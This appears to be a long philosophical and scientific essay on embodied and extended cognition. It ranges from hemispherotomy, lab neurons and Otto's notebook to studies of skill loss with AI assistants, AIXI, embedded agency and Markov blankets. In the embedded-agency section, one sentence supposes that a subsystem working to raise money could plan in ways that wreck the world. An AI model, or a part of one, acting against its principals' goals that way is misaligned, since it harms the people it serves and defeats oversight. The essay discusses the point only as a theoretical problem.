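Brain scans at first suggested that there might be mental activity in isolated hemispheres. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two children, and a computer classifier matched their isolated hemispheres to those of patients in a minimally conscious state. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied the default-mode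 network, a set of brain regions that become active together when people daydream or remember. They scanned 26 patients, eight of whom had isolated hemispheres with little enough damage in these regions to analyze. In those eight, activity across the regions still rose and fell together, independently of the other side.

Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Similar networks can persist in coma, under general anesthesia and in deep sleep, so finding one is weak evidence of conscious experience such as daydreaming.

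Recordings of electrical activity suggest the opposite. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2025) compares recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one hemisphere in the other three. After the operation, the isolated cortex produced strong waves slower than two cycles per second.

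The team also measured how steeply the signal's power falls from low frequencies to high ones, which helps distinguish conscious from unconscious patients. On this measure, the connected side of the brain looked awake, while the isolated side looked like a brain in deep sleep, deep anesthesia or a vegetative state. The pattern could last for years. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They call this provisional because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report experiences, so slow waves don't prove that awareness is absent.

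The operation cuts the cortex off from the outside world, but also from the brainstem and the thalamus, which help to keep a normal cortex awake. Losing contact with the world may therefore not be why the cortex falls asleep. Locked-in patients have lost almost all movement but kept the connections to the brainstem and thalamus, and they are conscious. The recordings show that the cortex needs more than blood to stay in a waking state, but not whether it needs information from outside or only stimulation from the rest of the brain.

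### Neurons in a dish

Researchers can control every signal that reaches neurons grown in a dish. Without input, a network of cortical cells tends to produce bursts in which most of the cells fire together. In 2005 Daniel Wagenaar, Steve Potter and colleagues suppressed these bursts by stimulating the cells through many electrodes at once. The stimulation carried no information about an environment, which suggests that almost any input may supply some of what isolated tissue lacks.

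Learning seems to need feedback on the results of action. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs connected human and mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signaled where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, predictable stimulus, and when it missed, they received several seconds of random stimulation. Rallies became somewhat longer within five minutes of play. Cultures that received no feedback about hits and misses did not improve.

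The improvement was small, and many neuroscientists objected when Kagan and colleagues described the cells as showing "sentience." The cells were "embodied" only in that their activity affected a simulation. Still, the comparison between cultures resembles Held and Hein's comparison between kittens, with much tighter control over the input. It supports the modest causal claim that these networks improved only when their activity changed the input they received next in an informative way.

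### What a vat would have to do

Philosophers have long imagined a brain floating in a vat of nutrients while a computer feeds it the signals it would get from a normal life. If its experiences would be just like ours, the body and the world seem to matter only as sources of signals. In papers published around 2010, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli replied by asking what the vat would have to do.

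The vat would need to supply oxygen and sugar, remove waste and hold the temperature steady. It would also have to respond to changes as they happened, because active parts of the brain need more blood within seconds, and hormones from the body affect the brain while the brain controls their release. The brain is also active on its own, so the computer couldn't simply play a recording. When the brain sent a command to turn the head, the computer would have to change the signals from the eyes, neck and inner ear to match. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that a vat able to do all this would in effect be a substitute body, placed in a real or simulated world. The thought experiment would then describe a brain with an unusual body.

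This is persuasive as an argument about what brains need. Dreams and paralysis suggest that the vat could sometimes omit the matching signals from eyes and muscles, but dreamers and paralyzed people still have hearts, lungs and hormones. The isolated hemispheres have those too, and they do not appear to be awake.

The vat argument is less persuasive as a case for the body being part of the mind. Someone who locates the mind in the brain alone can agree that the vat must do everything a body does, and still say that the body only sustains thinking, as an oven bakes a scone without being an ingredient. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that brain and body regulate each other so closely that no one can separate the process from the conditions that support it. But this regulation is a causal relation, and whether it makes the body part of the mind depends on what counts as a part, which is disputed.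 The substitute body also fits functionalism, since pumps and a computer would have replaced flesh by doing the same job.

What the vat must provide also depends on when the brain is put in it. An adult brain would bring decades of memories and skills, and might dream about its old life if the computer failed for a night. A brain grown in the vat would have only the memories and skills it had gained there. If such a brain develops as a kitten's does, the computer would have to let its attempts to move change what it saw, long before it could report its thoughts.

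## Tools, notes and other people as parts of thinking

A fielder gets useful information about a ball by running. People also make problems easier by rearranging nearby objects. A Scrabble player, for example, shuffles the tiles on the rack to see what words turn up. If the shuffling is part of how the player finds a word, it can seem arbitrary to say that the player's thinking happens only inside the body.

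### Turning pieces in Tetris

In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall down a screen one at a time, and the player turns them and moves them sideways to fill complete rows. On the traditional account, the player sees a piece, decides where it should go, works out the keystrokes and only then starts pressing keys. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) describe a program they wrote to play this way and compare its method with what people do.

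A player who planned first would turn each piece only as far as necessary. In the version of the game studied, each keystroke turned a piece by 90° in the same direction, so a shape with four distinct orientations would need zero, one, two or three turns, or 1.5 on average. Real players turned the pieces more than this. They often began turning a piece within about half a second of its arrival, and occasionally within a tenth of a second, when part of it was still hidden above the screen.

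Kirsh and Maglio concluded that many of these turns were *epistemic actions*, physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking faster, easier or more reliable. They call actions that simply bring the player closer to the goal *pragmatic*. They estimated that turning a piece by 90° with a key takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to select the key, while imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200. A player who wants to know whether a piece would fit sideways can therefore find out sooner by turning it and looking.

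The rough estimate for mental rotation comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. Their average response times were all between about 0.6 and 1.3 seconds, even for shapes that already pointed the same way, so the estimate seems to include the time taken to look at both shapes and press a button. The rotation alone probably took less time, which would make the key's advantage smaller.

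Two other habits are better evidence. Players were more likely to turn a half-hidden piece early when they couldn't identify it from its visible part or its column. Turning it exposed the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players also sometimes moved a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count columns. They did this in only about 1% of drops, mostly long ones. The average drop was 13 to 16 squares, depending on the players' skill, but 19 to 20 squares when players first moved the piece to the wall. Moving a piece away from where it needs to go makes little sense unless the player learns something from it.

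*Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray, 2011) examined 173 games of Tetris by 59 players, most of them recorded at tournaments. On its loosest measures, apparent epistemic actions became more common as beginners improved and then rarer, and the best players made very few. This contradicts the view, which some researchers have drawn from the Tetris work, that experts rely on such actions more than beginners do. The decline makes sense if practice speeds up mental rotation until pressing the key no longer saves time. But this version of the game showed each new piece in full, so players had no reason to turn pieces early. The paper also notes that keystrokes alone don't show whether a player is checking a column or has changed their mind. Together, the experiments show that people sometimes think by moving pieces, but not that they do so more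 often as they become skilled.

### Finding a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a larger task, navigating a US Navy ship near land. His *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats the ship's whole navigation team as one system that computes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes how a team of up to ten people found the position of a helicopter carrier, usually every three minutes.

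At an agreed moment, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship look at three landmarks through telescopic sights. A scale linked to the ship's gyrocompass gives each landmark's bearing, which is its direction in degrees. The sailors report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then sets each bearing on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart. If a lighthouse bears 045°, it lies northeast of the ship, so the ship must be on a line running southwest from the lighthouse.

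Two such lines would give a position, and the third provides a check. The three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, and a mistake in one bearing makes the triangle larger. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, which the team can compare with the depth on the chart.

The sailor at the sight only has to find a landmark and read three digits, leaving the plotter to work out what they mean for the ship's position. Neither has to do trigonometry, because the plotter draws lines on the chart instead. The three-minute interval also makes the arithmetic easier. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* explains that dividing the distance covered by 100 gives the approximate speed in knots. This works for distances in yards because a ship moving at one knot covers about 101 yards in three minutes. A ship that has moved 1,200 yards in that time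 is therefore making about 12 knots.

The organization of the team also affects how well it catches mistakes. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed surprisingly many errors on several ships, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them. Sailors start with the simplest jobs, such as reading bearings, and move on to plotting. A plotter who sees a large triangle has therefore usually done the job in which the mistake occurred and can guess what went wrong. Testing each sailor alone would not reveal how this order of jobs helps the team catch mistakes.

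Once, the gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbor. The team then had to calculate each bearing by adding four numbers: the ship's heading by magnetic compass, two corrections to it, and the landmark's direction relative to the ship. After more than 30 position fixes, the two men doing the sums settled into adding the first three numbers once and using the total for all three landmarks, which reduced the work from nine additions to five. Nobody had planned this method. Each man had adjusted to what the other asked for and when, and Hutchins concluded that the organization had discovered the solution before any of its members did.

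This strongly supports the explanatory claim, because describing any one sailor's thoughts would not explain how the ship's position was worked out. But according to Seifert and Hutchins, one person usually does the calculation alone on the open sea, and the ship needs a team only when the work comes too fast for one person. The case also doesn't show that the team has a mind of its own, since one could accept everything Hutchins observed and still say that the sailors did all the thinking and passed the results to one another.

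### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known argument for the constitutive claim in *The extended mind* (1998), which begins with three Tetris players. One rotates a shape in their head, another presses a key to rotate it on the screen, and a third, in the future, uses a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the third player's thinking. The computer does the same job for the second player, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

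Clark and Chalmers generalize this into what philosophers now call the *parity principle*: anything in the world that we would readily count as part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head is part of that process. Its location doesn't matter, and it doesn't have to resemble anything a brain actually does.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just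 as Inga's memory guides hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there instead, though nothing inside his head would have been different until he looked at the page.

Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is always there, and Otto rarely acts without it when it has relevant information.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
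- He automatically accepts what he reads in it.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They have doubts about the fourth, because people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. The other three amount to reliability, easy access and trust.

Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is by reading it. They think this adds an unnecessary step, since nobody explains Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it. Otto could lose the notebook, but a blow to the head could also damage Inga's memory. Otto has to look at a page, but they say that calling this perception assumes that the notebook is outside his mind, which is the point in dispute.

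Another reply is that Inga also lacks the belief until she thinks of it. The philosopher Brie Gertler favors a narrow view of the mind like this, which excludes stored beliefs. Clark and Chalmers consider this perhaps the most consistent way to resist their conclusion, but it would imply that people who are asleep or absorbed in a film have almost none of the beliefs that others normally credit them with.

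### Connected to a mind or part of it

Adams and Aizawa object that interacting with a cognitive process does not make something part of it. They mock the inference that it does by asking why the pencil thought that two and two make four, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. Their objection applies most directly to the first half of the argument, where Clark and Chalmers point out that a person linked to an outside object performs worse if someone takes the object away, just as they would if they lost part of their brain. But a person also thinks worse without oxygen, and that doesn't make oxygen part of their thinking.

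Clark replied that nobody thinks the pencil does arithmetic. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't see a spiral either, but it is part of the system that does. The pencil's link to the mathematician is supposed to make it part of a larger thinking system in the same way. This answers the joke, but it leaves open which links are close enough. Otto's case depends less on his link to the notebook than on the notebook doing the same job as a memory, so critics have to show that the job is different.

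Adams and Aizawa propose a test for what counts as cognitive. Ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, while brain states, they argue, have meaning without any such agreement. On their test, a process that involves only meaning set by agreement is not cognitive. Clark objects that people can work out whether some doctors are also pilots by picturing two overlapping circles. The meaning of the circles is a convention, but picturing them is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa can reply that other brain states involved have meaning that doesn't depend on convention. That seems right, but the system made up of Otto and his notebook also includes such states, because Otto's brain is part of it.

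Rupert's objection relies more on psychology. People remember words better if they came up with them than if they only read them, and learning to pair one word with another can make it harder to learn a new partner for it. Otto's notebook shows neither of these well-documented effects. He can, for instance, cross out one address and write in another as easily as he wrote the first. If psychologists put notebooks and brains in the same category, "memory" would lose much of its usefulness as a scientific term.

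Clark answers that these details don't matter to whether something is a belief. An alien whose memory never confused old pairs with new ones would still remember things. But a definition loose enough to include the alien may include far too much. The philosopher Mark Sprevak argues that a functionalist who accepts that the alien remembers must also count very casual uses of books and computers as parts of the mind, and he takes this as a reason to doubt functionalism. Clark and Chalmers's four conditions would exclude many such cases, but Sprevak replies that people's own memories often don't meet those conditions. We forget things, find them hard to recall and distrust what we do recall, but the memories are still ours.

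### Could an experiment decide?

Rupert argues that people merely use their tools, while Clark argues that tools can be part of thinking. Both would expect Otto to get lost without his notebook and Tetris players to press the key when it saves time.

Destefano and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose between remembering information and looking it up according to how much time or effort each took, with no general preference for either. Clark has used such findings to argue that the brain selects resources regardless of where they are. Rupert can accept the findings and say that they show how a person chooses tools. Choosing a tool without bias doesn't make it part of the person, just as a bus isn't part of a commuter who takes it whenever it is faster than cycling.

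Experiments can still test the premises. If notebooks and brains followed many of the same detailed laws, Rupert's argument from psychology would fail. If the best predictions about people's behavior required treating each person and their tools as one unit, Clark's description would be more attractive. Even then, Rupert could call the unit a person using tools. Formal tests of where an agent ends would have a similar problem, because someone has to decide what the tests should measure.

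The better scientific description depends on the question. Researchers who want to know how the ship finds its position should study the team and its charts. But to learn how a child's arithmetic improves between the ages of six and eight, they need to follow the same child through many pencils, teachers and calculators, as Rupert has argued. Clark allows that the brain and body assemble the larger systems, which gives them a special role. Rupert's description can account for all the evidence about Tetris, the ship and Otto, and it lets researchers keep track of the person when the tools change. It seems the better default, though calling Otto's notebook part of his memory may be more useful to someone deciding how seriously to treat its theft.

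### Thinking with an AI assistant

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies his view to systems such as ChatGPT. He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and other things, and he compares the fear that AI will make people stupid with the complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory. As one example, he cites a 2023 analysis of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, which found that they made better decisions and more novel moves after superhuman Go programs appeared. Clark also recognizes risks, and thinks people will need to learn when to trust an AI system and when to question it. He thinks designers should make this easier.

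In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) goes further and argues that language models can become part of how people think and act. Noller also discusses critics who consider this picture too harmonious. Jesper Aagaard warns that some technologies distract people or erode their skills. Unlike Otto's notebook, many digital tools serve a company's interests, which may conflict with the user's, as another critic, Haraldsen, points out.

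An AI assistant meets the 1998 conditions only in part. A phone makes it nearly always available and easy to consult. But when it writes a new answer, the user can't have already accepted that answer, and accepting it automatically would be unwise because language models sometimes make things up. An assistant that only retrieves the user's own notes is much closer to Otto's case. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions for most people, and a chatbot that answers from its training or from the web seems to fail for much the same reasons. One can also ask whether the files in which an AI agent keeps notes are part of the agent.

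### When the assistant is taken away

Researchers can measure what people who use an assistant can do without it, whether or not the assistant is part of the mind. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In four sessions, students practiced mathematics with their usual books and notes, with a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that had teachers' hints and was instructed not to give away answers. They then took an exam without any help.

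With the ordinary chatbot, students scored 48% higher than the control group during practice but 17% lower on the exam. With the tutoring version, they scored 127% higher during practice and about the same as the control group on the exam. Many users of the ordinary chatbot just asked for the answers, and it was wrong about half the time. Today's models make far fewer mistakes, which would help students during practice but might give them less reason to work through a problem themselves.

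Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. They completed two tasks using a software library they didn't know, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

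Grace Liu and colleagues (2026) ran randomized experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of working with AI, people did worse on their own, and were more likely to give up, than those who had worked without it. The experiments measured performance right after people lost access to the AI, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

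Other experiments have found that using AI can improve how well people do later without it. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in a physics course at Harvard. Each of the 194 students tried both, on different topics. Tests taken without the tutor showed that they learned more than twice as much with it, in less time. The instructors had designed the tutor to take students through problems one step at a time. Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practiced writing cover letters with AI wrote better ones without it than people who had practiced alone. Just seeing an example written by AI helped about as much, so people may have learned from good examples rather than from working with the assistant.

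The students and programmers were mostly learning something new, so their results are weak evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence on that question comes from four clinics in Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study covered 1,443 patients, but neither they nor the doctors were randomly assigned, so differences in the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

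A defender of the extended mind could say that testing these people without AI is like testing Otto without his notebook, and that if they will always have the assistant, their score with it is what matters. Rupert would say that the unaided score shows what the person has learned. The two sides could agree on every score and still disagree about whose ability it measures. In practice, people need some ability of their own even if they never lose access, because someone has to notice when the assistant is wrong. Otto can safely accept whatever he reads in his notebook because he wrote it himself. A student who accepts a chatbot's answers just as automatically meets one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions but has no way of catching its mistakes.

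## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Experiments can't settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Mathematical theories of agents need a boundary between agent and environment, but most simply assume one. In these theories, the agent sends actions to the environment, the environment sends back observations, and nothing else passes between them.

### A player outside the game

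*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this picture to a person playing a video game. The player, Alexei, sees only the screen and touches only the controller. The game is a function that turns button presses into pixels, so Alexei can ask which presses lead to the best result. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can reach it.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes this picture to its limit. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and no computer can run it exactly. AIXI begins with every computable environment it might be in, each in the form of a program *q*. A program that is ℓ(*q*) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. After each observation, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced something else. At step *k* it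 chooses the action

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular sequence of observations and rewards. The bracket is the total reward from now until the final step, *m*. Each "max" picks the best action at one step, and the sum after it averages over what the environment might send back.

The sealed boundary lets us define the best action exactly, even for an agent that doesn't know which world it is in. Under some assumptions, AIXI also provably does reasonably well in every computable environment.

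AIXI can't be part of any world it considers, because those worlds are computable and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that, for the same reason, AIXI can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

AIXI also can't represent damage to itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a dualist because its policy, or rule for choosing actions, stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. Suppose a robot running something like AIXI could drop a brick on its own computer. One of its programs might predict that rewards stop after the brick falls. But in the formula, AIXI chooses every later action by the same calculation, so it can't represent a blow that leaves the robot running but makes it choose badly.

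### An agent inside its world

Real agents are more like Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clean channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She can think about herself and try to improve herself, and she consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant derive four problems from these features, which they regard as aspects of a single one:

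- Decision theory: how can an agent compare its options when its choice is just another fact about the world?
- Embedded world-models: how can it reason well when the true description of the world is too big to be among its hypotheses?
- Robust delegation: how can it build a more intelligent successor, or improve itself, without losing its original goals?
- Subsystem alignment: how can it keep its own parts from working against it? A part assigned to raise money for saving the world might make plans that raise money and wreck the world.

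The problem of decision theory can arise even in a trivial choice. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. A common method is to calculate the expected result of each action, given that the agent takes it. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns zero probability to taking the $5, and the calculation for that option divides zero by zero.

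An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse by taking the $5. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the $5 gives a better result than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let *P* be the statement "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

1. If *P* is provable, an agent with enough time will find the proof and take the $5.
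2. The first half of *P* is then true. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if *P* is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove that this is so.
4. According to Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement. *P* is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

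People easily take the larger bill, so being part of the world doesn't prevent good choices, but we lack a theory of how they make them. A player outside the game can imagine pressing each button. A theory of agents inside the world has to explain what it means for an agent to consider an action it can prove it won't take.

### Moving AIXI into the world

The most direct fix is to have AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI, and they proved that its predictions can fail in a world with two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. For some sequences of presses, it never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the button. But no computer could generate such a sequence, and joint AIXI might never press the buttons in that order. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to one also removes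 the failure in any deterministic world.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer another version, reflective AIXI, which gives the agent and the environments access to the same hypothetical device, called an oracle. The agent is then no longer more powerful than everything else in its world, so the world can contain other agents like it. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited time to compute, so it is unclear how it would handle improving itself.

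In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further and treated the agent as just some of the bits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this view assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. It also doesn't specify which bits make up the agent, a question researchers have tried to answer with Markov blankets.

### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as an aid to statistical reasoning. Let *i* be the states inside a system, *e* the states outside it and *b* the states of the boundary. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

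*p*(*i*,*e*|*b*) = *p*(*i*|*b*) *p*(*e*|*b*)

Once someone knows the state of the boundary, learning about the outside gives them no further information about the inside, and vice versa.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a burglar alarm that responds to movement. A neighbor, Gloria, sometimes phones the owner when she hears it. Suppose that something moves in the house on 20 of 100 nights, and that the alarm sounds on 16 of those nights and on 4 of the other 80. Gloria phones on half the nights when it sounds, whatever set it off, and never when it is silent. She therefore phones on 10 nights, and something moved on 8 of them, so a call raises the probability of movement from 20% to 80%.

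On the 20 nights when the alarm sounded, something moved 80% of the time, Gloria phoned 50% of the time, and both happened 40% of the time, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.5. If someone already knows that the alarm sounded, her call adds no information about whether something moved, so the alarm is a blanket between the movement and the call.

In a larger network, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The full example includes a burglar and a cat, either of which can cause movement, and power surges, which can also set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it could also explain the alarm. Another neighbor, John, has tinnitus and sometimes phones when there is no alarm, so the blanket of "John phones" is the alarm and his tinnitus.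 The same network has a blanket for each variable, or group of variables, that someone might want to put inside one.

Some of these blankets make strange borders for an agent. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick. A command from the patient's brain can activate the same neurons. If the brain's command is the inside, the spinal neurons are its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's blanket. Choosing the spinal neurons as the inside instead keeps the hammer in the blanket and adds the brain's command to it.

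### A cell membrane in a simulation

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have used Markov blankets to define living things. According to their *free energy principle*, a system that persists behaves as if it were minimizing free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly its internal model fits what it senses. The principle requires a boundary between the system and what it models, and the Markov blanket serves as that boundary. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, through which the inside usually affects the outside.

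In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that attracted and repelled one another at short range. After the soup had settled, he recorded which particles electrochemically affected which others, labeled the eight most densely connected ones "internal" and worked out their Markov blanket. On a plot of the soup, the blanket surrounded the internal particles much like a cell membrane. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues later argued that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that smaller blankets can assemble into larger ones, from cells up to whole organisms.

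Bruineberg and colleagues object that this mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the system it describes. The soup's membrane depended on several of Friston's choices. He counted electrochemical forces but not the other forces in the simulation, and he could have started with more or fewer than eight particles. The forces also acted only at short range, so it is unsurprising that the particles affecting the middle of a clump were the ones around it. In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Marco Facchin adds that the method is circular as a way of finding agents, because a researcher must decide which variables make up the system before working out its blanket.

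Supporters have answered in different ways. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, argues that Pearl and Friston use the same mathematical object in different settings, much as the number 1 is followed directly by 2 in the whole numbers but not in the real numbers. He also regards blankets, like all scientific models, as useful fictions. Friston replies that blankets model the real boundaries of real systems. He accepts that no single blanket is privileged but denies that this makes them arbitrary, because nature has many real divisions. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) instead places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder," since an agent has to form its own idea of where it ends to tell which events it caused.

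Ramstead's answer protects the mathematics but gives up on using Markov blankets to settle where a mind ends. Friston's answer still allows that use, but only if something besides the formula picks out the right blanket. The free energy principle itself seems too broad to do this, since Bruineberg and colleagues note that researchers have applied it to the Earth's climate and to the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

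### How common are blankets?

The two sides also disagree about how common blankets are in real systems. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) shows that in systems out of equilibrium, as all living things are, two parts can affect each other only through a third without that third part being a blanket. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) replies that blankets are rare in small systems but almost universal in large ones. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), which takes the same side, acknowledges that the work behind this claim weakened the concept to "soft blankets" that don't completely seal off the inside. But if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one can't be what distinguishes an animal from a cloud.

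Living things also exchange matter with their surroundings and change shape. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the earlier difficulties to treating blankets as static, and proposes blankets that move and change with the object.

Memory is a more basic problem. In another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl show that if the boundary's present state is a blanket, the inside can only hold information about the outside that the boundary also holds at that moment. Suppose a bird has hidden seeds in one of two trees, each equally likely, and always remembers which. When it can see neither tree, the probability that the seeds are in the left tree and the bird remembers the left tree is 1/2. If its senses at that moment were a blanket, the probability would be 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The bird's eyes and skin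 are therefore not a blanket in this sense, because the bird remembers where the seeds are when it can no longer sense them.

Including the past solves the bird's problem. Given what the bird saw when it hid the seeds, both the location and the memory are certain, so their joint probability equals the product of their separate probabilities (1 = 1 × 1). Friston mentions that researchers can define blankets over a system's whole path through time instead of its state at one moment. If the outside affects an agent only through its senses, the agent affects the outside only through its actions, and the two had no earlier connection, then the full record of sensing and acting separates them. AIXI has this boundary. For a real animal, the record would also have to include everything else that gets in. A complete record of what the underfed mice saw and did would not be enough to predict how their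 visual neurons responded, because weeks of scarcity had changed those neurons through a hormone.

### Who does the acting?

Ecological psychologists in Gibson's tradition approach this boundary by studying perception. The pattern of light that reaches an animal's eye depends on the surrounding surfaces, the animal's position, and how it moves. Even a person who keeps still can see part of their own nose. Many ecological psychologists conclude that an animal and its surroundings define each other, and that perception depends on both.

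Some proponents of the ecological view nevertheless hold that agency belongs only to the animal. A fielder and a ball together produce the changing angle that guides the catch, but only the fielder is trying to make the catch. On this account, agency depends on whether a creature can start its own actions. An animal can refrain from acting, whereas a plant bending toward the light is continuing processes it can't refrain from. Others attribute agency to the whole system of organism and environment.

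Locating agency in the animal gives a better answer than the blanket does in the knee example. Only a kick that the patient intends is the patient's action, even though a kick caused by the hammer goes through the same spinal neurons. But "starting an action" is hard to define without already knowing where the animal ends. The causes of an intended kick also run back through the brain to events outside it, such as the doctor asking the patient to kick.

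### Doing without agents

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, suspect that the concept of an agent is itself the problem. They found no agreed definition in the literature, and some formal definitions are so broad that thermostats or even soap bubbles might qualify. Properties such as autonomy and intention are also difficult to measure. They suggest that people look for agents partly because we naturally divide the world into objects with borders.

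They propose reserving the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things. AI systems that only seem to pursue goals would be "agentic," and ordinary tools "non-agentic." In their view, a language model transforms large arrays of numbers, and describing it as having beliefs or plans adds nothing to the mathematics. They would rather researchers study the dynamics of whole systems, models of the world, and how materials can compute.

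Gardner and Baulin's complaint about definitions is fair, but a complete numerical description isn't always the most useful one. Someone playing against a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to keep its queen, without knowing anything about its code. They accept that talking about what a system wants can be a helpful shortcut. Their own classification needs boundaries too, because we have to decide what belongs to a system before we can tell whether it produces itself.

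### Separable for what, and for how long?

A Markov blanket is most useful for testing the explanatory claim. If the record of a chess program's inputs is a blanket, anyone who has that record and the program can predict its next move without knowing who the opponent is. Predicting which positions it will face ten moves later requires knowing something about the opponent, and predicting whether it will still be running next year requires knowing about its owner and the electricity supply. The program can therefore be separated from its surroundings for the first prediction but not for the other two.

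This kind of independence is compatible with complete causal dependence. The alarm separated Gloria's calls from movement in the house, even though movement caused most of them. Likewise, an animal can have a blanket around it and still need what lies outside the blanket.

The formula also doesn't determine which boundary to use when several satisfy it. When Otto reads the address in his notebook, the reading is an observation if the boundary is at his skin and an internal event if the boundary also encloses the notebook. While he walks down a familiar street with the notebook closed, a model of Otto alone may be enough to predict his next few steps. But a model that predicts which museum he will reach by the afternoon has to include what is written in the notebook.

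## What language models know without a body

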